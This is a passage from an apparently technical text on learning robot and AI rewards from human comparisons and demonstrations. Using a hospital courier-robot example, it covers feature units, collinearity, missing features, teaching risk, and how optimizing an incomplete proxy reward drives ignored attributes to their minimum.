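Rescaling a feature can change these predictions even if the person doesn't care about it, because a feature with a weight of zero still contributes to the distance. Bobu and colleagues simulated people who grouped paths partly by average position, which had no effect on reward. The program doing the inference didn't have those position features, but the new model still inferred the objective better than the standard one. The researchers were cautious about this result because a missing feature that made every option distinct would bring people's choices close to the standard model.

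The measure also affects how much a program learns from each demonstration. Under the standard model, the program learns too little from a demonstrated path with many similar alternatives and too much from an unusual one. Twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a mug, and the researchers repeated each inference with ten different random samples of alternative paths. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, the new model gave more consistent results from single demonstrations with samples of 10, 30 or 100 paths. When the researchers pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, the standard model was more consistent, although they couldn't tell whether it was also more accurate. One feature in these tasks was a distance and another was a sum of squared velocities, and the two have no natural common unit.

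Bobu and colleagues note that a designer can compare the trajectories directly instead of their features. But then the designer has to decide how to weigh a difference in one joint's angle against a difference in another's.

### Attempts to remove the unit

A common remedy is to standardise each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. The result is the same whether the designer started with metres or centimetres, but it depends on which examples are in the data.

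If the log contains routes A, B and C once each, the standard deviations are 1.70 minutes and 2.45 metres. If all positive directions of the standardised weights are equally likely, A is best for 49% of them. Suppose the log also includes a trip on which the robot got stuck in a lift, taking 60 minutes and passing 5 metres of patients. The standard deviation of the minutes rises to 24, so a given standardised weight now implies a much smaller penalty per minute. A is then best for only 4% of the directions, even though nothing about the person has changed.

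Another remedy is to rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) does this for features that a neural network has learned, using their largest and smallest values in training. For the courier, A would be best for exactly half of the directions, because A and C are the extremes on both features. The stuck trip would again reduce this to 4%, because each feature's unit depends entirely on its two most extreme examples.

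*MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) scales its features using policies that imitate experts. It first learns a separate reward from each expert's demonstrations, then uses those rewards as features and learns their weights from comparisons. The prior covers non-negative weight vectors of length at most 1. This limits the weights but not the rewards they multiply, so if the rewards are large, the answer to a single comparison can rule out most of the plausible weights. To prevent this, *MORAL* divides each reward by the absolute value of the total that a policy imitating that expert receives.

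The method removes the original unit, since a reward that is ten times larger also has a total that is ten times larger. The new unit is the amount this expert gets. For penalties, unlike gains, this means that the better an expert does at avoiding something, the more it initially counts. Suppose one expert minimises time by taking A, for 2 minutes, and another minimises closeness by taking C, for 2 metres. The units are then 2 minutes and 2 metres, and A is best for the same 37% of directions as before. If the second expert had instead worked in a building with a corridor that passes only 0.1 metres of patients, the unit for closeness would be 0.1 metres, and A would be best for only 2% of directions in the original building. An expert who avoided patients completely would make the program divide by zero. Peschl and colleagues later adjust the weights using people's answers, which can correct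 a bad starting point.

A designer might hope to escape the problem by dropping the features and putting a uniform prior on the reward of every action in every state. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prove that this isn't neutral either. If every such reward is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, some policies can be optimal for more of the reward functions than others. They replace this prior with ones that limit the value of each state and the cost of choosing a worse action, and that make every deterministic policy equally likely to be the expert's. (For noisy experts, the corresponding result covers policies that give every action at least some minimum probability.)

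In each state the expert visits, averaging over all the rewards that fit an optimal expert gives the expert's action a reward of 1 and every other action 0. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, the researchers reversed the effects of the arrow actions, so that "left" moved the agent right. The agent then mostly tried to repeat the expert's actions, which would be the wrong behavior for a person who wants to reach a particular place.

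Treating behaviours equally also has odd consequences when the features mean something. If all weight directions are possible, including negative costs, B is best for 7% of them, all for people who like both delay and closeness to patients. A prior that made the three routes equally likely to be best would raise B's share to a third. If the hospital opened a fourth route, the prior would have to change again, although a new corridor is no evidence about what anyone wants. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that the equality might not hold in a new environment, and present their priors as mathematical tools, without assuming that an expert's reward comes from them.

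A designer can also state the prior in terms of a trade-off. Suppose the hospital's staff are confident that a minute is worth between half a metre and 20 metres, and the designer spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of that value. A is best when a minute is worth more than 1.5 metres, and the probability of that is ln(20/1.5)/ln(40), or 70%. If distance is measured in tens of metres, the limits become 0.05 and 2 and the threshold becomes 0.15, so the probability is still 70%. This prior is no more neutral than the others, but the staff can argue about whether half a metre is too low. It would be harder for them to argue about a limit on the length of a weight vector.

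## What can be learned when the data barely vary a feature, or vary two together?

A designer who lists every relevant feature may still learn little about some of the weights if the data barely vary one feature or always vary two together. Coverage is how much the data vary each feature, and each combination of features, that matters later. A short calculation shows how coverage limits what a program can learn from comparisons.

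### How much a comparison reveals

Write Δφ for the features of option 1 minus those of option 2, and set β to 1. The person picks option 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−w·Δφ)). If they do, the log-probability of the answer is ln p, and its slope with respect to w is (1 − p)·Δφ. If they pick option 2, the slope is −p·Δφ. Differentiating again gives −p(1 − p)·Δφ·Δφᵀ in both cases, where Δφ·Δφᵀ is the matrix of products of the entries of Δφ. Adding this up over all comparisons and dropping the minus sign gives the information matrix:

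I = Σ p(1 − p)·Δφ·Δφᵀ

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) base their analysis in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* on this matrix, which measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from the best ones. With plenty of data, its inverse approximates the variances and covariances of the estimated weights, so the variance of any combination u·w is about uᵀI⁻¹u. If the data contain no information about some direction, the matrix has no inverse, and the weights fail the rank condition for comparisons.

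Suppose two trips differ only in metres near patients, and each metre costs the person 1. The number of comparisons needed to estimate that cost with a standard error of 0.1 depends heavily on the gap between the trips:

| Gap in metres | How often the person picks the better trip | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | about 40,000 |
| 1 | 73% | about 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | about 230 |
| 10 | 99.995% | about 22,000 |

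A choice between two trips provides little information when the gap between them is small, because the answer is nearly random, or when the gap is large, because the answer is almost certain in advance. It provides the most information when the gap is such that the person chooses the better trip about 92% of the time.

With several features, the mix of comparisons matters too. For example, if the person with a = 2 and b = 1 answers 100 questions about A and C, the program can estimate 4a − 6b with a standard error of 0.31, but the answers give no information about 3a + 2b, the direction at right angles. Ten more questions about C and B allow it to estimate a and b separately, with standard errors of 0.73 and 0.48. If the program had divided the same 110 questions equally between the two pairs, the standard errors would have been 0.37 and 0.21.

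### Two features that move together

Suppose that in an old wing of the hospital, slower trips also pass more patients. Let the differences in minutes and in metres each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of ρ. To keep the algebra simple, treat p(1 − p) as the same for every comparison, and write N for p(1 − p) times the number of comparisons. Each diagonal entry of the information matrix is then N, and each of the other two is Nρ. Inverting the matrix gives

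variance of each weight = 1 / (N(1 − ρ²))

With ρ = 0.95, 1 − ρ² is 0.0975, so the variance is about 10 times what it would be with uncorrelated features. Statisticians call this problem collinearity. It does not affect all combinations of the weights equally. With N = 100, the standard errors are:

| Quantity | Uncorrelated features | Correlation of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| a or b alone | 0.10 | 0.32 |
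| a + b | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| a − b | 0.14 | 0.63 |

The correlated data determine the sum of the two costs slightly better than uncorrelated data would, but they barely determine how that sum is split between them. If the true costs are a = 1 and b = 1, estimates of 1.4 and 0.6 would not be surprising.

Testing the estimates on more trips from the old wing would not expose the problem, because the feature differences in those trips rarely lie along the only direction in which the weights are uncertain. The expected squared error in the predicted reward difference is the average of ΔφᵀI⁻¹Δφ over such trips, which is 2/N, or 0.02, whatever the correlation. With k features it is k/N.

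The error matters when the robot can choose a route that separates the two features. In a new building with the original routes A and C, the person with a = b = 1 prefers C, which scores −8, to A, which scores −10. With the estimates of 1.4 and 0.6, C scores −9.6 and A scores −7.6, so the robot takes A. Estimates from the correlated data get this choice wrong about one time in four, compared with about three times in a thousand for uncorrelated data with the same N.

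An optimizer also makes such cases more likely than chance would, because it searches for the option with the highest estimated reward. If the program has underestimated the penalty per metre, the search favours routes that save minutes by passing more patients. Neural reward models can go wrong in the same way with features that nobody listed.

### A feature that never varied in training

In the extreme case, a feature has the same value throughout the data. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target, preferably on dirt paths rather than grass. The designer doesn't think about lava, and the test maps contain none. A robot that later encounters lava and optimizes this reward as written has no incentive to avoid it and may drive through it.

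Their solution treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, to be read in the light of the maps the designer had in mind. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote, and φ̃ the feature expectations they produce in the training world. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write weights that lead to good behaviour there, as judged by the true weights w:

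P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β·w·φ̃)

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible w:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w)·exp(β·w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior. Z(w) sums exp(β·w·φ̃′) over all the rewards the designer could have written, where φ̃′ is the feature vector each would have produced in training. If the training world has no lava, the lava entry is 0 in φ̃ and in every φ̃′, so the weight on lava affects neither the exponential nor Z. If the prior also treats that weight as independent of the others, observing the designer's reward does not change its distribution.

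Computing Z exactly is impractical because each term requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One sums over a random sample of possible rewards. The other treats φ̃ as the average of β expert demonstrations and runs maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on them.

A robot that maximises expected reward behaves as if the average weight were certain, so knowing that a weight is uncertain doesn't make it more careful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weight vectors from the posterior and choose the path with the highest worst-case reward across them.

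Suppose the courier robot can take a route F that lasts 1 minute, passes 6 metres of patients and crosses 3 metres of wet floor, a feature that no training route had. With a = 2, b = 1 and no weight on wet floor, F scores −8, which is higher than A's −12. If the sampled weights on a metre of wet floor range from −5 to 5, F's worst case is −23, so a robot that chooses by worst case stays on A.

This caution depends on where the designer puts the feature's zero. Suppose the feature is the trip's metres of wet floor minus 3, so that F scores 0 and A scores −3. A's worst case is now −12 − 15 = −27, while F is certain to get −8, so the cautious robot crosses the wet floor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and compared three reference points for the reward. The average of the features seen in training worked best in their tests, and using it here would make the robot choose A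 again. They also found it safer to take the worst case separately at each step of a path, because then no single sampled weight vector has to be the worst for every kind of terrain at once.

The experiments tested the method on simulated grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava. In one version, the robot had a feature for lava that was always 0 in training. In another, two sensors agreed about every cell in training, but in testing one identified lava as grass and the other identified it as the target. Because the sensors were perfectly collinear in training, the designer's reward can't show which one to trust, so the cautious robot heads for a target on which both agree. In both versions, it entered lava less often than a robot that took the reward literally.

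A harder version had no lava feature. Each cell produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on its terrain, and the written reward came from examples of dirt, grass and target only. The cautious robot still avoided lava when the reward was a linear function of the 50 numbers. Both robots did worse when a classifier first assigned each cell to one of the three known terrains, because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target.

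The method can only be cautious about differences that the features can express. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if the features were the red, green and blue values of each terrain's colour, probably no weighted sum of them would approximate the true reward. A robot that avoids whatever is unfamiliar would also avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold.

### Corrections that change several features at once

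People can also create a correlation by accident. Someone who pushes a robot arm down because it is carrying a cup too high may tilt the cup as well. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*, studied how a robot should learn from such a push. The robot first works out the path the person seems to want, then updates its weights:

new w = old w + α·(features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

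The constant α sets the size of the update. If the push changes the cup's height by 0.4 and its tilt by 0.1, this rule changes both weights, although the person may have had no objection to the tilt. The alternative is to update only the weight of the feature that changed most, here height.

Twelve people tried both rules on a robot arm that carried a cup to a table. In one task, only the weight on height above the table was wrong, and in the other, the weight on the cup's angle was wrong too. The researchers chose the true weights and showed participants the planned path and the desired one. Updating one feature at a time led to significantly fewer updates in the wrong direction for both height and angle.

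The effect on the final weights was less consistent. When both weights were wrong, updating one at a time brought them significantly closer to their true values. When only the height weight was wrong, the overall difference was not significant. The angle weight ended closer to ideal, but the height weight ended further from it. The rule also had no significant overall effect on how well the arm moved during the task. The participants knew which rule the robot was using, so they may have adapted their pushes to it.

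The rule adds the assumption that a person means to change one feature at a time, and that the intended feature is the one that changes most. Which feature changes most depends on the units, so the researchers scaled the features to be equally sensitive. If the designer recorded tilt in units ten times smaller, the push in the example would change tilt by 1 and height by 0.4, and the robot would update the wrong weight. Learning from corrections has often relied on other assumptions. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) lists three: that people step in only when the robot's objective is significantly wrong, that they can tell accurately when a correction is needed, and that they weigh the precision of a correction against the physical effort it takes.

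### When caution has a guarantee

Zhu and colleagues work out what comparisons can guarantee when the reward is linear. Let Σ be the average of Δφ·Δφᵀ over n comparisons. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error u in the most likely weights satisfies

√(uᵀΣu) ≤ C·√((k + log(1/δ)) / n)

where k is the number of features and C depends on how large the features and weights can be. The left side is the typical error in predicted reward differences on the comparisons in the data. It can be tiny even if u is large in a direction that the data barely cover.

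Choosing the action with the highest estimated reward can therefore fail however much data there is. Zhu and colleagues give an example with four actions and true weights of −1 and 0.1 on two features. (A third feature is 0 for every action.)

| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

All but one of the n comparisons are between actions 1 and 2, which differ only in the second feature. The remaining comparison, between actions 2 and 3, is the only evidence about the first feature. The person mistakenly picks action 2 in that comparison with probability 27%. When this happens, the program gives the first feature a positive weight and chooses action 1 or 2, each of which is at least 1 worse than action 4. More comparisons of actions 1 and 2 can't correct this.

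The remedy in their paper is a pessimistic estimate. The program keeps every weight vector that is reasonably compatible with the data and judges each action by the lowest reward that any of them gives it:

estimated reward − f·√((φ − v)ᵀΣ⁻¹(φ − v))

Here f shrinks as 1/√n, and v is a reference feature vector. The program also measures the estimated reward relative to v. With action 3 as the reference, action 4 differs only in the second feature, which the data cover well, so its penalty soon becomes negligible as n grows. Actions 1 and 2 also differ in the first feature, which the data barely vary, so their penalty doesn't shrink. The loss from choosing the action with the best pessimistic estimate falls in proportion to 1/√n. As in inverse reward design, the choice of zero point matters, and Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

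The data need to cover only the difference between a good policy and the reference, but the program may miss a better option that the data don't cover. If the true weight on the first feature were +1, actions 1 and 2 would both be far better than action 4, but a pessimistic program might still choose action 4. Zhu and colleagues see their result as a justification for the usual penalty on moving a language model too far from the original, which keeps responses close to the kind that people have compared.

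*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) requires the smallest eigenvalue λ of the expected Δφ·Δφᵀ to be above zero, which means the data must vary every combination of features at least a little. The number of comparisons its analysis requires grows as 1/λ. For two features with variance 1, λ is 1 if they are uncorrelated and 0.05 if their correlation is 0.95, so the correlated pair requires 20 times as many comparisons. The paper also assumes that no policy under consideration makes any response more than a fixed number of times as likely as the original model does.

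Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, allow the matrix to be nearly or exactly singular, which requires a penalty on large weights to keep the problem solvable. The penalty adds a bias, which they count separately from the sampling error. In the old wing with N = 100, suppose the true weights are a = 1.8 and b = 0.2, and the program adds a penalty of 2.5 times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty hardly affects a + b but halves a − b, so the estimates average about 1.38 and 0.58, though they vary less from sample to sample than they would without the penalty.

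### Choosing what to ask

A designer who can choose the comparisons can make up for poor coverage. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about the pair with the largest value of ΔφᵀΣ⁻¹Δφ, the pair whose difference the existing data cover worst. For the person with a = b = 1 in the old wing, comparing A with B is a good choice, because A is 3 minutes faster and passes 3 more metres of patients. Ten independent answers to that question would cut the standard error of a − b from 0.63 to 0.20. Getting the same improvement from ordinary trips would take ten times as much data as before.

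Programs that choose their own questions need a good measure of how useful an answer would be. Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, explain that early methods chose the question expected to remove the most probability from the set of possible weights, but that this measure can favour degenerate questions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, for example, a question about two identical options gets the maximum score because each answer has a probability of one half under every weight vector, yet the answer reveals nothing. Choosing questions by expected information gain avoids this problem and leads to easier questions.

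A program gains at most one bit on average from each two-way question, whatever measure it uses, because it doesn't know the answer in advance. A teacher who knows the true weights can do better, for example by choosing a pair whose answer rules out three quarters of the remaining possibilities, which gives the program two bits. In simulations by Mirenzi and Admoni, a program with an ideal teacher needed about half as many rounds. The advantage shrank when four teachers took turns, because none of them knew what the others had already taught.

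Questions about real trips can only use combinations of features that occur. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* avoids this limit by using imagined trajectories. The method draws each feature's value separately, so features that always vary together in practice become independent. The two trajectories in a question differ in at most two features, which the paper suggests makes them easier to judge.

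The paper tested the method on simulated lockdown policy, insulin dosing and highway traffic, with a language model answering the questions from a written description of the objective. It measured how well the learned reward ranked 500 real trajectories, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the true ranking and 0 means no relation to it. For an insulin objective that prioritised health, the learned reward scored 0.85, while a reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description scored 0.27. For one of the traffic objectives, the learned reward scored about 0 and the directly written one again scored 0.27.

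When the answers came from the true reward, the method needed no more comparisons than two methods that learned from real trajectories, and often fewer. The other two methods also fitted neural networks and chose their pairs at random, so this result doesn't isolate the benefit of better coverage.

No person answered the questions in these experiments, and the paper leaves open whether people can judge trajectories that could not occur. Suppose a nurse has to judge a trip in which a robot travels 200 metres past patients in 1 minute. The robot would need to move at 12 kilometres an hour, so the nurse may reject the trip because it sounds dangerous. If speed isn't one of the features, the program will attribute the nurse's answer to the distance the robot travels past patients.

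Unfamiliar questions may also make people less consistent. If β were half as large for the comparison of A with B, each answer would carry a quarter of the information, and the program would need 40 answers instead of ten. That is still far less work than collecting ten times as many ordinary trips. But more answers would not correct the nurse's case, where the question itself introduces a consideration that the features leave out. A designer can often separate two features with unusual trips that people can still picture, such as A and B, which are both real routes.

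## What happens when a feature that matters is left out?

A feature that the designer forgot to list still affects the data, because people respond to it. The program can only attribute those effects to the features it has, which distorts their weights.

### The effect on the remaining weights

Suppose a person chooses between trips that differ in minutes and in metres travelled near patients, and each unit of either lowers a trip's reward by 1. The designer records only minutes. If one trip is a unit better on minutes and the two are equal on metres, the person picks the quicker one 73% of the time. Now suppose the quicker trip is a unit better on metres half the time and a unit worse the other half. The person picks it 88% of the time when it is better on metres and 50% when it is worse, for an average of 69%. A program that uses only minutes then infers a reward gap of 0.80, when the true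 gap due to minutes is 1.

The estimated weight has shrunk even though metres are unrelated to minutes. The logistic curve flattens towards the top, so metres raise the probability by 15 percentage points when they help and lower it by 23 when they hinder. If people gave numerical scores, the two effects would cancel, and the estimated weight would be right on average.

Matthews and Badi (2014), in *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials*, derived a formula for the size of the error. They worked on medical trials whose analysts leave out relevant facts about the patients, but the mathematics is the same. For one recorded feature with weight a and one missing feature with weight b, both normally distributed with variance 1,

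learned a ≈ (a + correlation·b) / √(1 + 0.346·b²·(1 − correlation²))

The numerator loads part of the missing weight on to the recorded feature. The denominator shrinks the result, and it depends only on the part of the missing feature that the recorded one can't predict. With a = b = 1:

| Correlation between the two features | Learned weight on the recorded one |
|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.86 |
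| 0.6 | 1.45 |
| 0.95 | 1.92 |

The learned weight can also have the wrong sign. If b is 2 and the correlation is −0.6, the learned weight is about −0.15, so a person who dislikes delay appears to like it slightly.

The formula replaces the logistic curve with a similar one based on the normal distribution. Matthews and Badi checked this approximation with simulated samples of two million. In one test, the analysis included one patient characteristic and left out another, each with a weight of 2. The true treatment effect was 0.5, but the analysis estimated it as 0.347, close to the formula's 0.350.

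A missing feature that is uncorrelated with all the others does limited harm. It shrinks the other features' weights, a result that Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, credits to a 1985 paper by Yatchew and Griliches. Cramer points out that the remaining weights keep their relative sizes. In 100 simulated samples of 3,000 choices, dropping one of two equally important features reduced the other's weight from 1.00 to 0.66 on average, but the remaining feature's average effect on the probability of a choice was 0.129 both before and after. The smaller weights make the person look less reliable, as if β had fallen. This causes trouble mainly when the learned weights must be compared with something on a fixed scale, such as a penalty that the designer set by hand.

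Correlation also changes the relative sizes of the learned penalties. Suppose the person also cares about the number of doors on a route, with the same penalty of 1, and doors are unrelated to minutes and metres. If the designer omits metres, whose correlation with minutes is 0.6, the learned penalties are 1.45 for a minute and 0.90 for a door, so a minute seems to matter 1.6 times as much as a door.

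In the old wing of the hospital, where minutes and metres had a correlation of 0.95, a designer who omitted metres would hardly notice. The learned penalty of 1.92 per minute accounts for nearly all of the penalty for both features, so it predicts choices there well. In the new building, the same person prefers route C to route A, but the program scores A at −3.8 and C at −11.5. With high confidence, it sends the robot along A, past the patients.

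A statistician can correct these errors if someone has measured the missing feature. In *Synthesis of clinical prediction models under different sets of covariates*, Yoneoka, Henmi and colleagues (2015) wanted to combine published models of disease risk that used different patient characteristics. Averaging the coefficients would have mixed quantities with different meanings, since a coefficient depends on what else is in its model. They used one data set that included all the characteristics to estimate how leaving out each one had shifted the remaining coefficients. When the missing features are not normally distributed, there is generally no simple formula, and the equations have to be solved numerically.

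More data of the same kind doesn't make up for a missing feature. Zolnouri and Cayci study a related problem, in which the program computes its features from an imperfect estimate of a hidden state. In their bound on the error in the weights, the part due to sampling shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, but the parts due to the wrong features and to the penalty on large weights don't. Their theory also uses a larger penalty when the features are worse, and for small feature errors this makes the last two parts proportional to the square root of the feature error. Cutting a small feature error to a quarter therefore only halves the part of the bound that more comparisons can't reduce.

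### When the missing information is about the person

The missing feature may describe the person answering rather than the options. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give the example of a chatbot that advises American students on university admissions. The company asks its customers whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often.

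Suppose 80% of customers lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grant and 20% gain 10, so the information is worth 1.2 units on average. The comparisons record which answer each customer preferred but not by how much, so the program scores the grant answer 1.39 below the alternative. A larger minority would make this estimated gap smaller, even though the size of the minority reflects only how many customers are poor.

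Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this. If people compare random pairs of options, and the reward can be any function of the option, the learned reward ranks options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats another one. Fitting people's numerical scores by least squares would instead recover the average value, even with hidden context.

Such context can also affect which options people see. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) explains that a learned preference has a causal interpretation only if no unrecorded factor influences both the options and the answers. For instance, if poorer students ask the chatbot different questions, differences between questions partly reflect differences between students, and the program can separate the two only if it has data on who is asking.

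### How much can the learner lose?

Wrong weights matter because they affect behaviour. Haug and colleagues derived a limit on the loss for a learner that imitates an expert without access to all of the expert's features.

The learner receives Aφ(s) instead of φ(s), where A is a matrix. If A is the single row (1, 0), the courier's designer has recorded minutes and omitted metres. A can also mix features. The learner's goal is to bring its observed feature expectations, Aμ(learner), close to the expert's, Aμ(expert).

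The learner can't detect a change in the feature expectations if A maps it to zero. With A = (1, 0), it can't detect a change in metres alone. These undetectable changes form the kernel of A. Haug and colleagues scale the true weight vector w to length 1 and define the teaching risk ρ as the length of its projection onto the kernel. The risk ranges from 0, when the person cares only about things the learner can detect, to 1, when the person cares only about things it can't. For the courier with a = 2 and b = 1, the scaled weights are (−0.89, −0.45), so omitting metres gives a teaching risk of 0.45 and omitting minutes gives 0.89.

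If the learner matches what it can see to within ε, then

|w·μ(learner) − w·μ(expert)| < ε/σ(A) + ρ·diam μ(Π)

The term σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches any direction at right angles to its kernel. When σ(A) is small, a large difference in some direction can look like a small mismatch to the learner. The diameter diam μ(Π) is the greatest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, so it limits how far off the learner's feature expectations can be.

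The proof writes the difference between the two vectors of feature expectations as the sum of a visible part and an invisible part. By the definition of σ(A), the visible part has length less than ε/σ(A), and since w has length 1, this part changes the value by less than ε/σ(A). The invisible part has length at most the diameter, and each unit of that length changes the value by at most ρ, so this part changes the value by at most ρ times the diameter. Adding the two bounds gives the theorem. If the learner sees every feature unchanged, then ρ = 0 and σ(A) = 1, and the theorem reduces to Abbeel and Ng's guarantee.

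The limit can be far above the actual loss. Suppose the expert tosses a coin to choose between routes A and C, averaging 4 minutes and 5 metres. A learner that sees only minutes might take A a third of the time and B the rest, which averages 4 minutes and 6 metres. With a = 2 and b = 1, this lowers the reward by 1 unit. The theorem's limit on the loss is 7.2 if the designer measures distance in metres and 40.4 if the designer uses tens of metres, because both ρ and the diameter depend on the units of the features.

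The worst case can occur in Haug and colleagues' corridor of five cells. The learner sees only the middle cell, where the reward is 0, so all of the weight is invisible and ρ is 1. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is worth 6.2, but the learner cannot distinguish it from its mirror image, which is worth −6.2.

The expert may therefore do better to demonstrate something worse. Suppose the expert goes to the middle cell and then moves back and forth between it and the cell to its right. This policy is worth only 2.1. But the only other deterministic policy that looks the same to the learner is its own mirror image, at −2.1, so the worst outcome is much less bad. (A learner that chose between the two candidates at random would average zero either way, so this advice is only for an expert who wants to limit the worst case.)

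### Does the best behaviour still look best?

In the corridor, even a demonstration of the best policy is suboptimal under every reward the learner can form, except the one that is zero everywhere. The best policy has an expected discounted total of 0.54 visits to the middle cell. If the learner assigns that cell a positive reward, a policy with 4.65 visits scores higher, and if it assigns a negative reward, a policy with 0.20 visits does.

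Haug and colleagues prove that this always happens when ρ is above zero, provided that the set of achievable feature expectations has a smooth boundary. A can be pictured as casting a shadow of that set, and the policies that look optimal to the learner are those on the edge of the shadow. If the set is a disc and its shadow falls on a horizontal line, only the disc's leftmost and rightmost points land on the ends of the shadow, so the best policy for any w that isn't horizontal lands somewhere inside.

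With finitely many states and actions, however, the set is a polytope, and the rule fails at its corners. For example, a person with a = 1 and b = 2 always chooses route C. Omitting metres gives a teaching risk of 0.89, yet C still looks optimal to a learner that sees only minutes. C is the slowest of the three routes, so the learner can suppose that the person likes delay. This is arguably worse than C looking suboptimal, because the perfect fit hides the mistake. The learner would take the detour of 10 minutes past 10 metres of patients if offered it, although the person values it at −30 and C at −10.

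Another theorem covers small risks. There is always some visible weight vector of length 1 under which the best policy falls short by at most diam μ(Π)·‖A‖·ρ/√(1 − ρ²), where ‖A‖ is the most that A stretches any direction. This bound shrinks to 0 as ρ does, so good behaviour looks nearly optimal when ρ is small, but the bound grows without limit as ρ approaches 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

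### Teaching the missing features

An expert who knows which features the learner can't see could teach it one of them, which for a robot might mean installing another sensor. In Haug and colleagues' model, each lesson adds a row to A. If any row were possible, the expert could add w itself, which would amount to telling the learner the reward. Haug and colleagues instead assume that the expert has a fixed list of teachable features and each time picks the one that lowers the teaching risk the most.

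Haug and colleagues tested the idea on grids like Abbeel and Ng's, with 20 by 20 cells and one feature for each of 100 small blocks of cells. They gave learners between 1 and 100 random combinations of these features and had them imitate an optimal expert. Performance varied less from learner to learner when the teaching risk was lower, which is consistent with the theorem. But learners often did well even at fairly high risk, and Haug and colleagues call their limit "overly conservative in general".

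The random combinations partly explain why high risks were common. A learner that sees ℓ random combinations of 100 features has a squared teaching risk of 1 − ℓ/100 on average, so even with 75 combinations, the risk ρ is about 0.5. At a given risk, learners did better when later rewards counted for more. An agent that discounts heavily has to find a good square quickly, so it needs to know where the nearby ones are, while for an agent that discounts little, knowing about one distant good square is enough.

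On smaller grids with a few very good squares and a few very bad ones, the method usually taught those squares first. In 100 larger random grids with 70 teachable features each, it clearly beat teaching features at random. A method that simulated the learner's response to every possible lesson did slightly better, but it took far longer and required knowing how the learner worked.

Computing the teaching risk requires the true weights and the matrix A, which suits an expert who is teaching a known machine. But a designer who has overlooked a feature has neither the full list of features nor their weights, so can't calculate the teaching risk of leaving it out.

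### Optimising without the missing feature

Haug and colleagues' learner imitates someone, which keeps its behaviour close to sensible along the feature directions it can observe. An agent that maximises an incomplete reward has no such constraint. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens to the attributes that the reward leaves out.

In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Every attribute uses up some of a limited resource, so only some combinations are possible. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy reward that increases with some of the attributes and does not depend on the others. The robot then gradually changes the world to increase the proxy reward.

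If this process settles, every ignored attribute ends at its minimum. If an ignored attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher proxy reward, so the process wouldn't have settled.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and values the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Only revenue and engagement are in the proxy. Suppose both start at 1 while diversity and well-being start at 7, and the system trades the second pair evenly for the first:

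| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy stays the same throughout the process, but it is a good guide for the first half and a bad one for the second.

The loss in this table is modest because diversity and well-being stop at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when the loss can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, any sufficiently extreme change to the world has to be impossible or undesirable, and at least one ignored attribute needs a low enough minimum. It is sufficient that the attributes contribute separately to both value and resource use, that the benefit per unit of resource never rises and eventually falls to zero as an attribute grows, and that increasing an attribute always uses at least a fixed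 amount of the resource.

For example, suppose the hospital's value is −exp(−speed) − exp(−quiet), with speed and quiet adding up to at most 10. With 5 of each, the value is −0.01. A robot that maximizes only speed lowers it to −1 if the minimum for quiet is 0, and to −148 if the minimum is −5. If the value were speed plus quiet, the robot could trade quiet for speed without limit and the value would stay at 10.

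The argument depends on competition for resources. In the old wing, quicker routes usually passed fewer patients too, so a robot that minimised time reduced disturbance by accident. But once the robot has found a route that no other route beats on both features, any quicker route passes more metres of patients, so saving more time increases disturbance.

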